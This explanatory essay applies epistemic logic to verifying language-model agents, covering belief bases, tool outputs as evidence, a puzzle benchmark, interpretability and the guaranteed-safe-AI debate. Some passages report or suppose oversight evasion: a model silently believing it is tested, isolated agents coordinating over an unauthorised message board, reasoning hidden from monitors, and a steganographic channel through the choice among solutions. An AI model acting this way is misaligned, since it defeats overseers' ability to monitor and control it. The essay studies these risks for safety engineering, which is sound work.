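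Requirements about knowledge have this weakness and another, because the engineer must also decide what it means for the agent to know something.

### Knowing everything the text implies

In an interpreted system, what an agent knows depends on its local state. For a language-model agent, the obvious choice of local state is the text in its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and each is a separate local state. By definition, the agent can then tell apart any two situations whose texts differ by even one token.

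Suppose the context contains the supervisor's rule "I approve exactly the invoices whose numbers are prime" and a request to pay invoice 1,000,003. Because 1,000,003 is prime, the invoice is approved in every state where the agent has this text, so K_a p is true. If the request is instead for invoice 1,000,001, the agent knows that the invoice is not approved, because 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901. The agent has this knowledge even if it has never tried to factor either number.

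The formal definition of knowledge assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from the text it has seen. Whether this matters depends on the requirement. The assumption is safe for secrecy, because an eavesdropper cannot deduce a secret that does not follow from its text. It is dangerous for a requirement such as "pay only if you know of the approval", because an agent whose text implies the approval passes the check, even though it may pay without having drawn that conclusion.

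An engineer can choose a coarser local state, for example by sorting all contexts into those that contain a valid approval message and those that don't. This gives two local states, which are easy to check. But the sorting is an assumption about what information the network extracts from its context, and only tests of the network can support it.

### Stored sentences and what follows from them

Another approach, in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), describes a state by listing the true facts and the sentences each agent has stored, called its belief base. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in its base. It considers possible every state where all those sentences are true, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all of those states.

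If the payment agent stores m and m → p, it explicitly believes both sentences but not p. It implicitly believes p, since p is true wherever both stored sentences are. Unlike an agent in a neighbourhood model, it can explicitly believe m without explicitly believing ¬¬m. A program can also easily enforce a requirement such as "pay only if p is in the belief base" by checking whether p is stored.

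In this framework, explicit belief involves no inference, and implicit belief involves every possible inference, as in relational models. Real agents are somewhere in between, and the framework does not describe how much they infer. An agent's stored sentences can also be false, so the logic is one of belief. To turn it into a logic of knowledge, the engineer has to allow only states in which every stored sentence is true.

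Belief bases make models much shorter. De Lima and colleagues use the example of the card game Hanabi, in which four players hold five cards each from a pack of 50. A relational model needs 5.5 × 10^23 states, one for each way of dealing the four hands. With belief bases, the engineer lists the sentences that each agent might store, and model checking takes polynomial memory.

The same sets of sentences can also represent goals, which the logics of knowledge leave out. If an agent stores the sentence "if α, then I get a reward", α counts as one of its desires, and every state where α is true attracts it. Suppose the payment agent stores "if the invoice gets paid, I get a reward". Every state where the invoice gets paid then attracts it, including those without an approval. The designer can add "if the invoice gets paid without an approval, I get a punishment". States with an unapproved payment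 then repel the agent too, but they still attract it as much as before. The definitions don't specify whether the attraction or the repulsion decides what the agent does.

### Tool results as evidence

A language-model agent's transcript contains sentences that nobody has reason to believe, even though it resembles a belief base. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, point out that common agent frameworks add whatever a tool returns to the context as an observation. The tool may be a database query or a second language model labelled "risk expert". If the first model sends its claim to the second for review, and the framework records the second model's approval as an observation, the claim gains support even though neither model has checked it against the world.

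Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling every tool as an observer (a sensor or a database), a computation (sorting or filtering) or a generator (a language model), and never treating a generator's output as an observation. They argue that better language models cannot remove the problem, because even a perfect generator produces claims rather than observations. This argument depends on the premise that only a connection to observations can justify a claim. Someone who thinks reliability is enough could accept a language model that misreads one scanned invoice in 10,000, and distrust a database full of typing errors.

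In a relational model, the tool's class does not matter. The agent knows that the invoice is genuine if it is genuine in every possible world where the tool returns "genuine". An engineer building that model has to know which tools can be wrong and when, but a framework that records every result the same way hides this information.

### Do language models reason as the logics require?

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested language models on puzzles for which dynamic epistemic logic determines the correct answer. In one puzzle, a coach tells each of ten gymnasts which of the others have reached the final, but not whether they have themselves. The coach then announces that at least one gymnast has got through, and asks everyone in repeated rounds whether they know their own result. Suppose you were told of one finalist, and she says in round 1 that she knows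 her result. She must have been told of no other finalist, so you did not get through.

The puzzle is a version of the Muddy Children problem. Gabay and colleagues used three classic stories of this kind and wrote four new ones. For each story there were 100 symmetric puzzles and 100 asymmetric ones, 1,400 in all. In the symmetric puzzles every agent sees all the others, and a short formula gives the round in which each agent learns its own status. In the asymmetric puzzles each agent sees a random selection of the others, no such formula exists, and a program finds the answer by eliminating possible worlds round by round. Each question came at the first moment when the agent could know its own status, so "I don't know" was always wrong.

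The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average a model's performance on the "yes" and "no" cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Classic, symmetric | New, symmetric | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (235B, thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

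A score as low as 0.08 probably means the model mostly answered "I don't know" where an agent in the logic would have known the answer.

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match puzzles to familiar patterns. But the asymmetric puzzles also take far more work, so a model could use the right method and still lose track. The announcement in them was that at least eight of the ten agents have the property in question, which leaves 56 possible worlds. Working out who would know in each world takes 560 checks per round, and the answer depends on two rounds of elimination. GPT-5's results are better evidence for pattern matching, because it did much worse on the classic stories than on logically identical new ones.

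The table leaves out five of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the symmetric Muddy Children puzzles, about what guessing would give. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, and only the first line counted, so a model that did not reason privately beforehand had to answer before it had worked anything out. Much stronger models have appeared since, and an agent that can run code could write the elimination program, which fits on a page. The study is therefore poor evidence about what the best agents of December 2026 can infer, but it does show that models can solve the textbook cases perfectly and fail on others with the same logic.

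Such failures also mislead agents that reason correctly. Suppose exactly one of ten children has a muddy forehead and the father has announced that at least one does. The muddy child sees no mud on anyone else, so she should know at once that she is muddy. If she misses this and answers "I don't know", each of the nine clean children will infer that she saw mud on their own forehead. All nine now believe something false, even though each has reasoned as the logic prescribes. The puzzles work only if it is common knowledge that everyone reasons perfectly, which is a strong assumption for a team of language models.

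### Reading beliefs from a network's internals

Instead of guessing what an agent has inferred, an engineer might look inside the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models for this purpose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One translates an activation, the list of numbers that represents the network's state at some point, into English. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this reading.

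However, a description that allows a good reconstruction can still be false, because the training does not directly reward faithfulness. A false detail could happen to help the second model. Even a correct description applies only to one activation in one run, whereas K_a p is a claim about every situation with the same local state, and a requirement covers every situation the system can reach.

Researchers also may not know what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, the model got 62 right (48.1 per cent). They found that a feature associated with refusal kept the network's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

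The model knew the answers it got wrong if knowledge is defined by local state, since the text was the same apart from the added sentence, but not if knowledge is judged by output. The intervention shows that the network could still produce the right answer, but not that it had already done so internally. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary. An engineer who wants to write K_a p into a specification would still have to choose between these meanings of knowledge.

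Two leading interpretability groups have meanwhile given up on explaining whole networks in the near term. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. These may catch a belief that matters in a particular run, but they don't supply the complete table of local states that a model checker needs.

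### A channel that nobody modelled

The environment can also differ from its model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had coordinated for several days over an unauthorised message board.

Suppose a model of a multi-agent system includes only an agent's own observations in its local state. If one agent sees the first four digits of an eight-digit password and another sees the last four, 10,000 passwords remain possible for each, so a model checker will correctly report that neither knows the password. But if the real agents share a message board that the model omits, one can post its four digits and the other will then know the whole password. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model no longer describes the system.

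Engineers can partly address this problem within the logic. The two agents would know the password if they pooled their information, which makes it distributed knowledge from the start. Engineers can require that the secret not be distributed knowledge. This guarantee holds whatever channels exist between the agents, provided the model also lets them act in any combination, since agents that coordinate may observe more. For abilities, engineers can similarly treat all the agents as one coalition with full information. Both precautions will reject some systems that are safe because their agents really are isolated, and neither covers a channel to someone outside the model.

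### Small probabilities and later versions

A relational model records only whether something is possible. If one approval message in 10,000 is forged, the agent never knows of an approval in a model that includes forgeries, but knows of one whenever a message arrives in a model that excludes them. A rule that lets the agent pay when the probability of approval is at least 0.99 avoids this choice. Given a message, that probability is 0.9999, so the agent may pay. However, about 100 in every million messages will be forged, and the agent will pay those too. Whether that is acceptable depends on the amounts, which are not part of the rule. Adding probabilities also reintroduces the undecidable cases that van der Meyden and Patra found.

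Further training changes the agent but not the formal model of it. The proof about the gate still holds, but after every update someone has to retest the assumption that the language model pays within ten steps.

Many AI systems also learn a model of their environment and plan with it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the safety of such models and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make them safe. Errors can enter at any stage, from the first observation to the feedback after an action, and can persist through later updates. Even without such feedback, errors add up over a long plan. If a model predicts 99.9 per cent of steps correctly and its errors are independent, a plan of 1,000 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A planner can make this worse because it looks for the actions the model rates highest, including those rated highly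 by mistake.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a model of the world. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. Proponents argue that testing covers only the cases someone has tried, and that society demands better evidence for aircraft and nuclear power plants. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are. He describes an automated procedure that turned a small network into a Python program, which his group then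 proved adds numbers correctly, including numbers the network had never seen. The proof does not involve the network's weights, but the method works only if a readable program can express what the network computes.

Critics hold that the world model is the weak point. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Failures can occur between any two adjacent levels. The double payment is a failure between the first two, and a forged message is one between the last two. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world, and would prefer to analyse the threats directly.

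Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but the proofs covered only errors in the program, not the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would seem to require a model of the whole body.

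A reply posted under Dickson's essay calls this a straw man. One of the proposals was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a body. But the check covers only listed pathogens, so this narrower property is provable largely because it leaves out the harms that are hardest to foresee.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the programme's side, accepts that no model is perfect but argues that none needs to be. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is sound as long as the temperature does so. If a sound model includes everything that could happen, a proof that nothing bad happens in it also holds in reality. Similarly, adding the world with the forged message made the first payment model less precise and more trustworthy.

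Adding every possibility that nobody has ruled out can make a model unreliable for checking requirements about knowledge. The more worlds an agent considers possible, the less it knows. Adding worlds is therefore safe when checking that the payment agent knows of an approval, but unsafe when checking that an eavesdropper cannot learn a secret. Suppose encrypted approvals are always 40 bytes long and encrypted refusals are always 41. A model that allows any length for both includes everything the real system can do, but an eavesdropper in the model learns nothing from the length, while in the real system the length reveals the decision. To guarantee secrecy, an engineer needs a model that does not overstate the eavesdropper's uncertainty.

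The reply also describes a design that lets a powerful controller act only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The powerful controller may drive as long as that distance stays clear, and the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead. This works where mistakes can be reversed until the last moment, but not for secrets, because an agent with perfect recall never forgets one it has learned.

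An AI system might also hide a message in its choice among solutions that all pass the check. If 1,024 solutions pass, the choice can carry 10 bits. The reply proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the programme "vaporware" and objects that a run-time monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection about monitors is weaker than the others. The guarantee has the form "if the world model is sound, the system is safe", and a monitor tests whether the model is sound by comparing its predictions with what happens. But the monitor can detect only deviations in what it observes, so it would miss an unknown message board.

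The more serious challenge in those comments concerns AI systems that can manipulate people, because checking them would require a sound model of human psychology. A model that allowed a reader to do anything after reading a text would be sound, but then no text could pass the check. Proponents respond by limiting their claim. They present the approach as safety engineering for particular uses, with specifications that exclude certain states, and not as a solution to every risk from AI. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to narrow, well-understood uses when they argue that the approach is feasible, and to general AI systems when they argue that it is necessary. This objection applies to Tegmark's proposal to make unproven general AI illegal, but not to the more limited claim in the reply.

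Since 2024, the critics' argument about verification has failed, but their argument about world models still stands. Dickson expected that AI would not help much with verification until it was too late. By 2026 AI systems were writing long proofs that computers could check, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page presents work on how language models make software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This helps with the verifier but much less with the world model, because a proof checker cannot check whether a definition fits the world. In mid-2026, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. Proponents can reasonably reply that a research programme needs more than two years and that AI can also help to write and criticise models, but neither reply shows that the approach works.

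### Does epistemic logic help agent foundations?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done much of the research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. In the forum discussion *Is epistemic logic useful for agent foundations?*, a student asks whether a summer course in epistemic logic would be worthwhile. The course seems relevant because MIRI's work relies heavily on logic, and epistemic logic is about what agents know and believe. However, MIRI's research guide does not include epistemic logic, which mostly ignores probability, while MIRI's approach to knowledge is Bayesian.

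The objection about probability is only partly right. Logicians have combined knowledge with probability, though many of the resulting logics are undecidable. A textbook Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so it is as logically omniscient as an agent in S5, and switching between the two theories does not help model agents that miss logical consequences.

One answer in the discussion recommends learning epistemic logic because few people in the field use it, so an outsider may find results that others have missed. The most successful use of modal logic in agent foundations gives this some support, since a short calculation in a relational model shows that FairBot cooperates with its copy. But the modal operator in that calculation means that a proof exists, not that an agent knows something, so the example supports learning modal logic more than epistemic logic.

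Another answer concerns communication between agents, as in the gossip problem. Each agent starts with a secret, and in every call two agents tell each other all the secrets they know. The minimum number of calls for n agents to all learn every secret is 2n − 4 when n is at least four, so ten agents need 16 calls. With a message board that everyone reads, ten posts are enough. Such results hold for any agents that can store and repeat a message, however badly they reason, and are directly relevant to how fast supposedly isolated agents could pool what they have seen.
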